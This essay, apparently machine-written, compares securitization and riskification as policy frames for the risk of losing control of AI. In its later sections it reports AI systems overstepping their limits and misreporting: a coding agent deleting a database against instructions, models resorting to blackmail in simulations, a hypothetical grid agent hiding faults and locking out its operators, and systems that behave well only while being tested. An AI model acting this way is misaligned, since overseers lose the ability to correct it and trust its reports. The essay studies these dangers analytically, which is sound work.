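# Riskification versus securitization as frames for AI loss-of-control risk

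## Securitization, riskification and loss of control: what the terms mean

Securitization and riskification are terms from the study of international relations for two ways of presenting a danger. Securitizing an issue means presenting it as a threat to something's survival, so that an audience accepts emergency measures. Riskifying an issue means presenting it as a set of conditions that could make harm possible, so that people accept lasting precautionary governance. A government relies on securitization when it mobilises its army against an invader, while writing building codes for an earthquake zone is closer to riskification.

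Scholars developed these ideas by studying cases such as the Cold War, migration and climate change. The ideas also apply to artificial intelligence, now that legislators and AI companies have begun to plan for the possibility that people lose control of an AI system. They can describe that danger in either way, and their choice may affect what they do next, particularly whether they monitor the AI systems or the other countries building them.

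### How an issue becomes a security matter

Securitization theory comes from the Copenhagen School, a group of scholars at the Copenhagen Peace Research Institute. In the 1990s, scholars in their field were arguing about what the word "security" should cover. It had traditionally meant a state's military defence against outside threats, and a newer generation wanted to add poverty, human rights and the environment. The Copenhagen School studied how an issue comes to be treated as a security issue. The standard statement of the theory is Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde's *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), and Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) goes through its definitions one at a time.

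A securitization has five parts. A speaker, usually someone with standing such as a minister, claims that a threat endangers the survival of a referent object, which is something people already accept has a right to survive. The speaker then asks for emergency measures, which the ordinary rules would not allow. Finally, an audience, which may be the public or a small circle of officials, has to agree.

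Suppose a defence minister tells parliament that a foreign AI project will leave the country defenceless within a year, and asks for the power to requisition every large data centre. The foreign project is the claimed threat, the country is the referent object, and parliament is the audience. The Copenhagen School calls the minister's appeal a securitizing move. It securitizes the issue only if parliament grants the power.

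Researchers can lose sight of the audience because speeches are easy to collect and acceptance is hard to observe. Stritzel (2007) criticises the school's attempts at a full theory for internal tensions and vagueness, which also matter in practice. A researcher might find a hundred alarming speeches about AI, each a securitizing move, but whether they add up to a securitization depends on what the listeners then permitted.

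The school borrowed its account of speech from the philosopher J. L. Austin, who pointed out that some sentences do things as well as describe them. Saying "I do" at a wedding is the usual example. E-International Relations' *Securitisation Theory* gives a political one. Calling the migrant camp at Calais "the Jungle" portrayed it as lawless and dangerous, which prepares listeners for a certain kind of response. Wæver's *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995) applied the idea to the word "security" itself. When a state representative says it, the state claims a special right to use whatever means will block the development in question.

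Such an act can fail, and Wæver's main example is Eastern Europe in 1989. For decades the communist governments had linked "order" to the survival of the system, and a loyal elite had supported each call to restore it. That year the elites lost confidence in themselves, nobody was willing to make the call, and the regimes collapsed from the centre.

The referent object is most often a state, but the 1998 book also allows for an economy, a religious community, a local species or the planet's climate, so humanity can be one too. Securitization on that scale is called macrosecuritization, and securitization on behalf of one nation is called national securitization. In 1995, Wæver had held that the concept of security refers to the state and that no tradition of "security" in non-state terms existed. The later book relaxed this position, but the vocabulary and institutions of security did grow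 up around states defending themselves against each other. This still matters for AI because listeners may well think of the nation when a speaker invokes security on behalf of humanity.

### What the theory leaves open, and what normal politics is

Securitization theory studies how people come to treat an issue as a security matter, which is a separate question from whether the danger is real. Critical Legal Thinking compares terrorism with traffic. Road accidents kill many more people each year, and societies accept them as a given, while governments since September 2001 have used terrorism to justify mass surveillance, the suspension of civil rights and continued war. Terrorism is still harmful, but the number of deaths cannot by itself explain which issues get emergency treatment. Wæver makes the converse point that ecological dangers are no less serious for fitting the usual logic of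 security badly.

So a person can say that politicians have securitized AI without taking a position on how likely an AI catastrophe is. Someone who thinks a catastrophe is nearly certain could agree with someone who thinks it is science fiction that politicians have securitized AI.

Securitization takes an issue out of normal politics, where people bargain over it, regulate it and trade it off against other goods. The Copenhagen School sorts issues into non-political ones, which governments leave alone, political ones, which get public debate and a share of the budget, and securitized ones. Issues can move either way along this scale. Desecuritization is the move back from emergency to normal politics, and Wæver's slogan for it was "less security, more politics".

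Wæver's case is détente, the easing of East-West relations in the 1970s and 1980s. Eastern governments regarded almost any contact between their citizens and the West as a danger to the system. Western negotiators, above all those of Willy Brandt's West Germany, tried to remove some of the threats to those governments and so some of their excuses. Wæver reads much of the diplomacy over human rights as a negotiation about which kinds of contact a regime could still block by extraordinary means. He credits détente with a softening that helped make the revolutions of 1989 possible, but not with causing them.

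The Copenhagen School generally prefers to return issues to normal politics. Its members see security as a failure to deal with an issue that way, as E-International Relations notes in another introduction to the theory. Emergency powers escape legal and political checks, and Wæver adds that power holders can always use the security label to gain control over an issue. Critics answer that some dangers are too grave for normal politics. Michael Albert and others have argued that the climate crisis ought to be securitized because nothing less will mobilise the necessary resources. Much the same disagreement arises over AI, between people who expect human extinction within a few years and would not be reassured by ordinary bargaining, and people who fear emergency government.

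### Riskification

Riskification came later, out of a dispute about whether risk had become the new security. Some writers argued that it had, because talk of risk lets governments make exceptional measures permanent and direct them at hypothetical dangers. Corry's *Securitisation and 'riskification'* (2012) took up that claim and gave risk a political logic of its own. Gaan, who applies the distinction to climate change, restates it in terms of causes. Threat-based security deals with the direct causes of harm. Risk-based security deals with constitutive causes, the conditions that make a harm possible, and answers them with long-term precaution. If an AI system shut down a power grid, the system's actions would be the direct cause. The constitutive causes might include an operator's decision to give it administrator access and the commercial pressure that made the decision look sensible.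 Here, "threat frame" means a description that follows the grammar of securitization, and "risk frame" means one that follows the grammar of riskification.

### Misalignment and loss of control

Misalignment occurs when an AI system pursues aims that its developers or users did not intend. Loss of control occurs when people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. Either can occur without the other. Operators may still be able to switch off a misaligned system, and they may lose control of a system that has no wrong aims if it breaks down in a way that nobody can halt.

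Official definitions of loss of control differ a good deal, as Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) found in the *Loss of Control Playbook* for Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI defines it as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The International AI Safety Report's definition is stricter, requiring that AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. A bill by the American senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal has a broader definition that includes any system that behaves contrary to its instructions. An AI agent that cheats on a test would arguably meet the European definition and the senators', but it would fall far short of the Safety Report's.

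Stix and colleagues went through 130 works to see what researchers describe when they write about loss of control. They found 40 scenarios, of which only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic damage. They rated those 12 by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm), and used the results to define three degrees of loss of control.

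Deviation covers events that cause some harm or inconvenience and are easy to contain. In one case, a coding system wiped a production database after its user told it to change nothing. In another, OpenAI's agent Operator bought a product when its user had asked it only to find the cheapest option. Stix and colleagues set the upper limit of deviation at about $1.4 billion in damage.

Bounded loss of control covers very damaging events that people can contain, but only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. The *Playbook* takes its example from a published scenario in which an AI system locks human administrators out of critical infrastructure, drastically slowing hospitals and ports. People eventually take the systems offline, but the AI resists removal and recovery is slow.

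Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as an event can be. The example is human extinction, which would leave nobody to regain control.

Eight of the 12 scenarios were bounded, four were strict, and none was a deviation. Stix and colleagues conclude that the term "loss of control" should not cover deviations, and they judged in 2025 that no real event had yet been more serious than a deviation. Their scale is less precise than it looks on the chart because they used the same dollar estimate for severity and persistence. It therefore cannot distinguish a terrible event that ends quickly from a mild one that nobody can stop. They also acknowledge that extinction may be over-represented because it is easier to quantify than most outcomes.

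The referent object changes from one nation at the bottom of the scale to the whole species at the top. The lower boundary, $1.4 billion, is an inflation-adjusted figure from a US government assessment of dangers to homeland security. The upper boundary comes from the idea of an existential catastrophe, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

### When the answer is aimed at a rival

Officials may respond to the danger of an uncontrollable AI system as they would to a rival state, by planning to build one before another country does. Wæver's discussion of the environment suggests how this might happen. He argues that security has conventionally been a contest of wills between states, and that people who use its language tend to look for threats abroad and think in terms of "us" and "them". He warns that this habit is likely to draw attention away from a country's own contribution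 to the problem. He was writing about pollution, but people who treat AI as a national threat would have the same difficulty recognizing the danger from a domestic laboratory that trains a misaligned system.

Another relevant term is the security dilemma, from international politics. One state arms for defence, others cannot tell that its purpose is defensive and arm too, and all of them end up less secure. With AI the outcome could be worse than usual, because the "arms" might themselves be the source of the danger. A state that rushed its own development to stay ahead would then be adding to that danger.

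Attention to other states can be part of addressing loss-of-control risk. Stix and colleagues point out that strict loss of control could begin in one country and would affect every country, so each has an interest in making sure that others do not cause it. Two governments that inspect each other's laboratories for unsafe AI systems are monitoring both a rival and the technology. Counting how often a document mentions China or the United States would therefore show little about whether its focus has shifted away from loss of control.

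E-International Relations recommends asking of any talk about security whom it is for, what it is from and who is to provide it. For a text or policy on loss of control, four questions of the same kind bring out where its authors direct attention:

1. Who or what do they name as the source of harm? It may be an AI system and the conditions under which people run it, or it may be a foreign government.
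2. Who bears the duties? Rules for the companies that build and deploy AI point towards the systems. Tasks for armed forces, or controls on what a rival can buy, usually point towards the rival.
3. What does somebody monitor? Inspectors can look at a model's behaviour and permissions, or intelligence agencies can track how far a competitor has got.
4. What counts as success? People might keep the ability to correct and stop their systems, or one country might keep its lead.

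The *Playbook* is a useful test case because it refers to "national security" and "threats" throughout, yet its accounts of the causes of harm, who is responsible, what they should do and what counts as success all point to AI. It names misalignment and malfunction as the triggers of harm. It assigns duties to the people who decide where an AI system runs and what it can access, and calls for close monitoring of systems and testing before deployment. It defines success as ensuring that a faulty system never gets the access it would need to do serious damage.

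The defence minister could instead open with a warning about machines that escape human control, then ask for a crash programme at home and satellite pictures of data centres abroad, and report each year on the size of the national lead. Only the first answer, the source of harm, would treat AI systems as the danger. Naming a source of harm commits a government to very little, so where the four answers disagree, the duties and the measure of success are the better guide.

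## How security theorists distinguish a threat from a risk

An official who orders satellite pictures of a rival country's data centres and an inspector who checks what an AI system in their own country can access may both be trying to prevent a catastrophe, but they are dealing with different kinds of cause. Corry built the concept of riskification on that difference. According to *Interfacing risk logic, riskification, and risk governance* (Morsut and Engen, 2023), he objected that securitization theory had never made clear how a threat differs from a risk.

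### Corry's argument

The argument starts from the difference between direct and constitutive causes. When the sea floods a coastal town, the water is the direct cause of the damage, while the constitutive causes might be houses on low ground or streets that cannot drain. Barquet, Morsut and colleagues (2024) point out in *Variations of riskification* that the most crowded areas of Stavanger, Norway, are especially vulnerable to flooding, mainly because so much of the ground is impermeable. Nobody paved the city to harm it, and fighting an enemy would not make it safer.

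Each kind of cause calls for a different response. People who securitize an issue propose to defend something valuable against a threat. Corry associates securitization with measures against "external and ungovernable threatening others", which a government can repel or deter but not regulate. People who riskify an issue propose, in his words, "a plan of action to govern the conditions of possibility for harm". For example, a government can regulate where developers build houses.

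Defence acts on whatever is attacking, whereas riskification, as Corry describes it, leads to permanent programmes for "reducing vulnerability and boosting governance-capacity of the valued referent object itself". For the coastal town, that means better drainage, stricter building rules and a council with the staff to enforce them. A country that treated loss of control as a risk in this sense would work mainly on its own AI companies, power stations and regulators. Corry's riskification therefore does not by itself involve an outside enemy.

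Finally, responses to threats and risks last for different lengths of time. Morsut and Engen describe a threat as a concrete danger with a clear source and time frame, which calls for urgent action. A risk, in their account, may come from several sources at an uncertain future time and allows no direct response. Emergency measures can therefore end when an attacker withdraws, while a low-lying town will always need drains to manage its flood risk. The town's residents must still accept the cost of the drains, so riskification depends on persuading an audience, as securitization does.

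Riskification and securitization can be hard to tell apart. Morsut and Engen present COVID-19 lockdowns and compulsory masks as riskification, because authorities explained the measures openly and the public therefore saw them as legitimate. But lockdowns also suspended ordinary freedoms in response to an identifiable virus, which is close to what the Copenhagen School means by an emergency measure. Openness by itself doesn't make a measure riskification, since securitization also needs an audience's consent. By Corry's criteria, ordering people indoors looks more like defence, while improving ventilation in schools looks more like riskification.

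Corry tested his distinction on climate change, which many scholars believed politicians had securitized. Oels (2012) reports no evidence of extraordinary measures or undemocratic procedures in climate policy, so by the Copenhagen School's standard the securitization had failed, even though governments had responded. *Politics for the day after tomorrow* (2012) traces how apocalyptic images of a warming world rarely led to exceptional measures and instead supported risk management schemes. Corry's concept allows researchers to describe this outcome as a different kind of politics. Frightening language is therefore weak evidence of a threat frame, because someone can warn of the end of the world and then ask for a permanent inspectorate.

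### Threat, risk and normal politics side by side

Barquet and colleagues describe three ways governments might handle an issue: "threatification" (securitization in its original sense), riskification, and normal policymaking. Their example of normal policymaking is education, where debates follow the concerns of the field and have little to do with state security. The table combines their descriptions with Corry's distinction between causes. The sentences in its last row are invented.

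| | Threat frame | Risk frame | Normal politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| How people present the issue | Leaders publicly announce a threat to survival | Officials describe a serious danger that is always present | People treat it as one issue among many |
| What they try to change | The agent or event that inflicts harm | The conditions that make harm possible | Whatever problem the policy field is already debating |
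| What they propose | Extraordinary measures, outside ordinary procedures | Monitoring, modelling, precaution and more capacity to respond | Ordinary laws, budgets and compromises |
| Who leads | Political executives and security agencies | Often technical experts | The ministries and interest groups of that field |
| How long it lasts | Until the threat has passed | Indefinitely | Until someone wins support for a change |
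| A sentence about AI | "An AI system is copying itself beyond our reach, so the government must seize the data centres tonight." | "Companies give AI systems more access than anyone can supervise, so regulators must permanently limit that access." | "AI systems make costly mistakes, so parliament should weigh stricter liability against higher prices." |

The first two speakers could be worried about the same AI system and agree about how much damage it might do, but they disagree about where to intervene. The third speaker may be just as concerned about safety, but is willing to trade some of it for lower prices.

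The boundary between risk and normal politics is the hardest to find in practice. *Understanding variation in national climate change adaptation* (Rhinard, Morsut and colleagues, 2023), a study of Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands, found evidence of risk-oriented securitization presented as "business as usual". A licensing scheme for AI could look equally routine. One way to classify it is to see what officials do when precaution becomes expensive. If they keep the safety margin and look for savings elsewhere, they are treating the danger as a risk that deserves special priority. If they bargain over the margin as they would any other budget item, and give it up, they have returned the issue to normal politics.

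The word "risk" is also an unreliable sign of which frame a text uses. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, criticise researchers in existential risk studies, the field concerned with dangers to humanity's survival or long-term potential, for overlooking the difference between risks and threats. A paper can use the term "existential risk" throughout and still follow the grammar of threat by describing a looming danger that calls for emergency protection.

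### Protecting a nation or protecting humanity

People who frame a danger also have to decide whom they want to protect. Buzan and Wæver discussed the question of scale in a 2009 article on macrosecuritization. Hobson and Corry note that only some macrosecuritizations make humanity or the planet the referent object, and those are the relevant ones here. After the Second World War, thinkers such as Bertrand Russell and Günther Anders were already writing about nuclear weapons and the survival of civilisation.

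Securitization is harder to complete when the threat is to all of humanity, because no single audience can authorise emergency measures for everyone. Someone who speaks for humanity has to persuade many governments, each of which also has its own country to protect, whereas a defence minister can win over one parliament.

Nathan Sears, a scholar of international relations, made the most direct attempt to expand the theory. In 2020 he proposed a policy of "existential security", which keeps the Copenhagen School's grammar and replaces the nation with humanity. He held that the logic of security stays the same whatever people apply it to. Hobson and Corry doubt this. They point out that security language took its modern form after states such as the United States began replacing ministries of war with institutions of "national security" around 1940. Officials who use that language for the whole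 planet may end up applying national security practices to a global problem.

*What's at Stake in Securitising Climate Change* (2013) had already combined scale and logic in the case of climate change. It distinguishes three levels at which a referent object may lie (a territory, the individual or the planet) and two logics of securitization, one close to the Copenhagen School's and one in which the danger is much more diffuse. A simpler version for AI leaves out the individual level and has an invented example sentence in each cell.

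| | Threat frame | Risk frame |
|---|---|---|
| **The nation must be protected** | National securitization: "An AI agent has taken over our power grid, so the army must cut off every data centre it could be using." | National riskification: "Our hospitals depend on AI systems that nobody can audit, so they must always keep manual backups." |
| **Humanity must be protected** | Macrosecuritization: "Nobody will be able to stop the next generation of AI, so every government must halt training now." | Riskification on behalf of humanity: "Developers everywhere release systems they do not understand, so all countries need permanent inspections." |

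None of the four speakers mentions an enemy state. Securitization requires a threat, but the threat need not be a foreign government or even an agent. In Floyd's theory of just securitization, set out in *Symposium introduction*, an agent may intend or cause an existential threat, or the threat may have no agent behind it, as with a flood or a pandemic.

A speaker could still add a rival to any of the cells. This is very easy in the threat column, where the speaker needs something to defend against and a foreign government fits as well as an AI system. "A rival is about to build an AI that will take over our power grid" has the same structure as the sentence about the agent. In the risk column, a rival would more naturally appear as one of the conditions, for example as a competitor whose progress pushes companies to release systems early. A speaker who chooses the risk frame may still be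 hostile to the rival, but could also propose slowing those releases at home or negotiating with the rival so that both countries can slow down.

### Whether risk needs a theory of its own

Some scholars think that securitization theory can cover risk. Before Corry wrote, Didier Bigo had proposed to understand securitization as the routine practices of bureaucracies (recounted in Aradau and van Munster 2007, *Governing terrorism through risk*). Bigo looked at security professionals who manage dangers that have not yet arisen. If their everyday work already counts as securitization, there is less need for a separate word like "riskification".

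Barquet and colleagues also keep risk within securitization theory, placing policies on a scale from normal policymaking to classical securitization, with degrees of riskification in between. Rhinard takes a similar approach to climate adaptation at the United Nations and the European Union, using documents from 1972 to 2023 and interviews with officials. Rhinard argues that the United Nations first securitized climate change by emphasising long-term risk management, and that this approach then influenced European policy.

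Corry separates the two because he thinks securitization loses its precision if it covers everything done in the name of safety. He also thinks the separation clarifies what normal politics is. The scale has the advantage of leaving room for policies that mix the types, as real ones often do. But it measures how extraordinary the treatment of an issue is, while Corry's distinction concerns what people act on. A government might blockade a rival's imports of computer chips, or it might force every domestic AI laboratory to prove each month that it can shut its systems down. Both policies are drastic, but the first acts on another country and the second on the country's own AI systems. A researcher who recorded only how drastic they were would miss that difference. Corry's distinction is therefore more useful for studying where attention goes.

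Even so, the distinction between threat and risk cannot predict how an issue will fare in politics. *Emergency measures?* (McDonald, 2024) compares terrorism and climate change as security issues for Western states. Both are highly uncertain, and governments responded to both mainly with risk management. Terrorism still became prominent on the security agenda, although McDonald considers climate change clearly the more fundamental threat to life. Something other than the choice between threat and risk must explain the difference in prominence.

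### How risk assessment can create threats

A more serious difficulty is that officials who try to govern conditions may produce new threats. *Riskification and the production of threat* (Aanonsen and Knudsen, 2025) compares two systems that governments built to find dangers early. Prevent is the British programme for stopping people from becoming terrorists, and EINSTEIN is a system the American government used to detect intruders in its computer networks.

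Officials in Prevent long used a checklist of 22 indicators to decide who needed help. The British prison and probation service had developed the indicators by studying convicted terrorists, but officials applied them to people who had committed no crime. Aanonsen (2025) reports in *The technopolitics of cybersecurity* that schools, hospitals and others referred nearly 7,000 people in the year to 2023, about 63 per cent of them under 20. The indicators include a need for identity and belonging, a desire for excitement and "being at a transitional time of life", which describe a large share of teenagers.

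Corry's riskification was supposed to reduce the vulnerability of whatever people want to protect. Prevent officials were protecting British society by looking for its vulnerable members, so a teenager could be both someone to protect and a possible danger. The vocabulary later moved towards suspicion when officials replaced "vulnerability" with "susceptibility", after a 2023 review criticised the programme for paying too much attention to vulnerability and too little to individual agency.

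Early versions of EINSTEIN compared network traffic with signatures, which are patterns that engineers have defined in advance as signs of an attack. Later versions added anomaly detection, in which the software worked out the usual pattern of the data, kept updating it and raised an alert when something departed from it. Its engineers did not need to know beforehand what a danger looked like, whereas Prevent's assessors started with a picture of the dangerous person. In both cases, the design of the tool determined what its users would notice.

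Aanonsen and Knudsen conclude that the production of insecurity "has little to do with real or imagined risk", but their comparison shows only how a tool can turn an ordinary teenager or an odd burst of data into a possible threat. They do not measure how often the alarms were right, and an anomaly in a network may well be a real intruder. Aanonsen explains that accuracy is hard to measure for the terrorism checklists because outside researchers seldom get the data and very few people in the groups concerned commit terrorist offences.

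When a company monitors its AI agents for unusual behaviour, an alert could mean that an agent is evading supervision, or it could only reflect how an engineer defined "unusual". Someone has to investigate to find out which.

### What can go wrong with each frame

The usual objections to securitization are that it gives leaders exceptional powers and makes people think in terms of "us" and "them". Hobson and Corry think that enlarging the "us" to include everyone, which may seem to solve the second problem, creates others. People who spoke for humanity or civilisation in the past often excluded those they called savages. Today the most powerful states could present their own interests as humanity's, and a global security elite could decide what survival requires. A government that rejected an emergency treaty on AI might then be called an enemy of the species, even if it objected only to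 who would run the treaty.

The dangers of risk politics are less visible because no leader has to declare an emergency. Aradau and van Munster examine what they call precautionary risk, in which the possible harm is catastrophic and nobody can calculate its probability. Officials who see a danger this way conclude that they must prevent it by any means necessary. Loss of control lends itself to the same reasoning because the worst outcome is extinction and experts have no agreed way to estimate its probability.

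Aradau and van Munster found that governments and insurers in the war on terror kept trying to calculate the danger despite such uncertainty. The German sociologist Ulrich Beck had argued, by contrast, that modern societies face dangers that nobody can predict or insure against, so institutions can only pretend to control them. Private insurers continued to cover terrorism after the attacks of September 2001, with temporary support from the American government. Intelligence and police agencies reacted to uncertainty with an "insatiable quest for knowledge", profiling populations and extending surveillance. Aanonsen adds that precaution of this kind shifts the burden of proof from people who want to act to people who want to wait.

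Aradau and van Munster describe the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq, the targeting of Muslim communities and the indefinite detention of suspects in Britain as parts of the same precautionary government. This challenges Corry's distinction, because these measures were aimed at enemies. By his definitions they look like securitization carried out in the vocabulary of risk, since officials were acting against people they saw as threats rather than reducing vulnerabilities at home. Classifying the measures this way preserves the distinction, but it also means that risk language offers little protection against the politics of enemies, because security agencies can adopt it while keeping the same targets.

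The two frames may be most dangerous when combined. Hobson and Corry's example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, about technologies that could destroy civilisation, which they read as a case for planetary surveillance and pre-emptive policing. The threat frame makes such measures seem urgent, and the risk frame extends them to anything that might one day make a catastrophe possible. Hobson and Corry warn of a "total risk-security" that reaches into every part of life. For AI, this could mean monitoring every computer on which somebody might train a model.

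Risk politics can also achieve too little. Barquet and colleagues used documents and interviews to study flood adaptation in Dordrecht, Halmstad, Stavanger and Bergen. Local approaches differed, but all four cities treated climate risk as a technical matter and pushed wider social questions into the background. The researchers suspect that this technocratic approach, with its limited urgency, may have held back more innovative responses. If a misaligned AI were likely to escape within months, a gradual programme of risk assessments could be the wrong response even if carried out well.

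### When emergency measures might be permissible

Floyd rejects the view that securitization is always wrong. She thinks a government may reasonably take extraordinary measures in some cases, for instance against a highly lethal infectious disease. Scholars lacked a systematic way to tell justified cases from unjustified ones, so she adapted just war theory.

She sets five conditions for starting a securitization:

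1. An existential threat must really exist, with a sufficiently high probability of destroying the referent object or its essential character.
2. The referent object must deserve protection. Human beings qualify in their own right, while a state qualifies only if it meets people's basic needs and respects those of outsiders.
3. The people who securitize must sincerely intend to protect what they say they are protecting.
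4. They must expect to do more good than harm, and only protection from the threat counts as good.
5. They must have a reasonable chance of success, and a better one than less harmful alternatives would offer.

Three further conditions apply once the measures have begun. The measures must address only the threat that justified them, they must be effective while doing as little harm as possible, and the people who carry them out must respect certain human rights. Securitization that meets these standards is permissible, but Floyd thinks it becomes a duty only when ordinary politics has failed to deal with the threat.

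Her first condition would be the most contested in the case of AI. Someone who expects an uncontrollable system within a year may think it is met, while someone who regards the scenario as speculation will not. The conditions are easier to apply to a government that cites the danger of uncontrollable AI, obtains emergency powers and uses them to build such a system before a rival does. Unless that programme reduced the danger of losing control, it would break the rule that measures must address only the original threat. It would also cast doubt on the government's sincerity.

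Ian Loader, a criminologist who replied to Floyd in the same symposium, agrees with her that political theory can and should guide action, but he warns that it must account for how officials would receive and use its guidance. Officials often deny that they are securitizing anything, so they could say that her tests do not apply to them. They also act in moments of excitement and anxiety. Floyd's standard is so high that, as Loader notes, she concedes that no real securitization may ever have met it.

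Her theory also requires officials to end a securitization, ideally with a public announcement, once they have neutralised the threat. With AI, they might shut down a runaway system and give up their emergency powers the next day, but the company that trained it would still have its methods, computers and the same commercial reasons to try again.

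## Which description fits a misaligned AI

In a hypothetical case, a company trains an AI agent to run a national electricity grid and rewards it for keeping the number of reported faults low. A foreign competitor is close to releasing a similar agent, so the company cuts testing from a year to three months. Once in charge of the grid, the agent starts hiding faults from its operators. When they try to correct it, it locks them out.

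Nobody intended the agent to hide anything, so it is misaligned, and its operators have lost control of it. An investigator could blame the competitor's country, the agent itself, or the way the company trained and deployed the agent. The choice between the threat and risk frames depends largely on which of these the investigator blames.

### Three candidates for the source of harm

The foreign country is the weakest candidate. It did not train the agent, and if its AI industry vanished, the agent would still be hiding faults. The answer would be different if foreign spies had stolen the agent and used it to attack the grid, but that would be misuse of a system that did what its users wanted. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists loss of control, misuse and war between great powers as separate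 dangers. The foreign country is still part of the explanation, because competition with it gave the company a reason to hurry.

The agent is the direct cause because it hid the faults and shut the operators out. The constitutive causes are the reward for reporting few faults, the shortened tests and the decision to let one system run the whole grid.

American security agencies often separate such factors with the formula risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence, which the Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) applies to AI. In a burglary, the burglar is the threat, an unlocked door is the vulnerability, and the loss of the jewellery is the consequence. The grid agent is harder to sort because the weak testing was a vulnerability that also produced the threat. The Federation of American Scientists accepts that the line between threat and vulnerability may blur when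 poor oversight lets powerful AI systems become threats themselves, and it treats the formula as a rule of thumb. That seems right, because an analyst who scored the agent and the weak testing separately would partly be counting the same failure twice.

### Six points of comparison

Besides the source of harm, the frames differ on the five points in the table below. Most come from Corry's distinction and from the comparison of threat, risk and normal politics that Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, adapted from Rhinard and colleagues. Reversibility is an addition, included because the worst outcome of misalignment is permanent, whereas people usually learn to manage a risk from failures they survive.

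| | The threat frame fits if | The risk frame fits if | A misaligned AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of harm | An identifiable agent or event inflicts it | Many conditions make it possible | The system acts, under conditions that its developers and users created |
| Form of causation | Direct | Constitutive | Constitutive until the system acts, then direct as well |
| Is the danger external? | It comes from outside whatever people want to protect | It lies partly in how people run their own affairs | A domestic company may build it, though it may later operate beyond anyone's reach |
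| Timing | It is near, and people can tell when it has passed | It persists, and nobody knows when harm might occur | Nobody knows the date, and the warning could be very short |
| Reversibility | One failure could be final | People can recover and correct their mistakes | Anything from a deleted database to human extinction |
| Governability | People can only repel, deter or destroy it | Rules and supervision can change it | Governable during training and deployment, but perhaps not after a loss of control |

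Several answers in the last column change once people can no longer correct the system. Misalignment looks like a risk that companies and regulators can reduce until that point, after which the system looks like a threat. People may not be able to tell which description fits, because a deceptive system might pass that point unnoticed, and a gradual loss of control might have no such point.

### Why misalignment looks like a risk

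Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran simulations in which language models faced conflicting goals or threats to their continued operation. Many leading models resorted to blackmail, corporate espionage or other harmful strategies, even when they had acknowledged the ethical rules against doing so.

In *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural*, Sornette, Lera and Wu (2026) argue that it is a mistake to see malice in a model's blackmail. Language models learn from the written record of how people deal with each other, which is full of cooperation but also contains ultimatums, unequal treaties and debt traps. Blackmail combines coercion with exchange, since the blackmailer demands something in return for keeping a secret. On their account, a model produces it when its situation resembles those in which people have used it. Further training on human feedback makes polite and helpful patterns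 more likely but does not remove the others.

If this is correct, a system can do serious harm without hating anyone or having alien goals. People would have to look for the causes in its training, the incentives of the companies that deploy it and the situations where they put it. Chin (2025) points out in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* that "threat modelling", the phrase engineers often use for working out how something could go wrong, implies a threat actor, but some dangers from AI do not clearly have one.

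Developers in every country also share the problem. Barnett and Scher write that researchers have an extremely limited understanding of how the most advanced systems work and what goals they acquire in training. A laboratory in Beijing and one in California both face this problem, and closing one would not solve it for the other. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells note that risk politics often has no clearly defined "other", so it suits a shared problem like this one.

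Sornette and colleagues also distinguish exogenous shocks, which hit a society from outside, from endogenous ones, which arise within it. They class advanced AI as mainly endogenous because people build it from human data and for human purposes. In their view, it amplifies existing human conflicts. They accept that a particular company or state may still experience it as an exogenous shock, which is how the grid operators would experience their agent.

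Their explanation of the blackmail is an interpretation, because they did not run an experiment that could separate the imitation of human strategies from a goal the model had acquired in training. The origin of the behaviour may also matter less than they suggest, since an executive blackmailed by an AI agent has much the same problem whether the agent learned the method from diplomatic history or devised it independently.

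They also argue that nobody can align AI with humanity's best interests, because humanity has no consistent set of interests. This may be true, but misalignment can be much narrower. The grid company wanted to know about faults, and nobody needs a theory of the common good to see that the agent was working against it.

### Why misalignment looks like a threat

For practical purposes, something is an adversary if it adapts to the defences against it. A burglar who finds one window locked will try the next, whereas floodwater just runs downhill wherever engineers put the wall. A capable AI system could adapt in the way a burglar does without malice or consciousness.

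*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) reviews two ideas that explain why a misaligned AI might threaten people. The orthogonality thesis is the claim that intelligence and goals are independent, so a very intelligent system could have almost any goal. The instrumental convergence thesis is the claim that such a system would try to preserve itself and remove obstacles, whatever its goal. The usual illustration is Bostrom's imaginary superintelligence whose only goal is to make paper clips. It has nothing against people, but they might switch it off, and their bodies contain atoms it could turn into paper clips.

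This kind of behaviour would make ordinary risk assessment less reliable. An engineer who tests a bridge can assume that it will carry the same load after the test. An AI system that can recognise a test may behave well during it and differently later, so a good result could mean either that the system is safe or that it is hiding how it would behave outside the test. Evaluators could not settle this by running more tests of the same kind. They would have to plan as if the system might be working against them, for example by denying it access to the software that monitors it.

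The other argument for the threat frame is that strict loss of control is permanent by definition, so it allows no second attempt. By contrast, people were able to stop the AI agents that exceeded their limits in 2026 and then study what had gone wrong. A danger to survival that comes from an agent and allows no second attempt is close to the Copenhagen School's concept of security.

Chin compares a sudden loss of control with the military coup in Chile on 11 September 1973. Six months earlier, President Salvador Allende's coalition had increased its share of the vote to 44 per cent, from 36 per cent in 1970. The armed forces organised in secret and took power quickly, and Allende could do little. The comparison is imperfect, since the dictatorship lasted 17 years and a strict loss of control would never end. But the coup illustrates a problem with treating threats as external. The Chilean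 generals belonged to the state they overthrew, and hardly anyone would say this made them less of a threat. A domestically built AI system could be dangerous in the same way, so its origin is a weaker argument for the risk frame than it first appears.

The argument from finality weakens the case for relying on emergency measures, because if the warning is short and the loss permanent, an emergency response will probably come too late. People have to act before a dangerous system exists, by governing the conditions under which companies build one. Chin similarly concludes that, for sudden loss of control, the useful measures come mainly at the beginning, such as halting development when models approach dangerous levels of skill at automating AI research.

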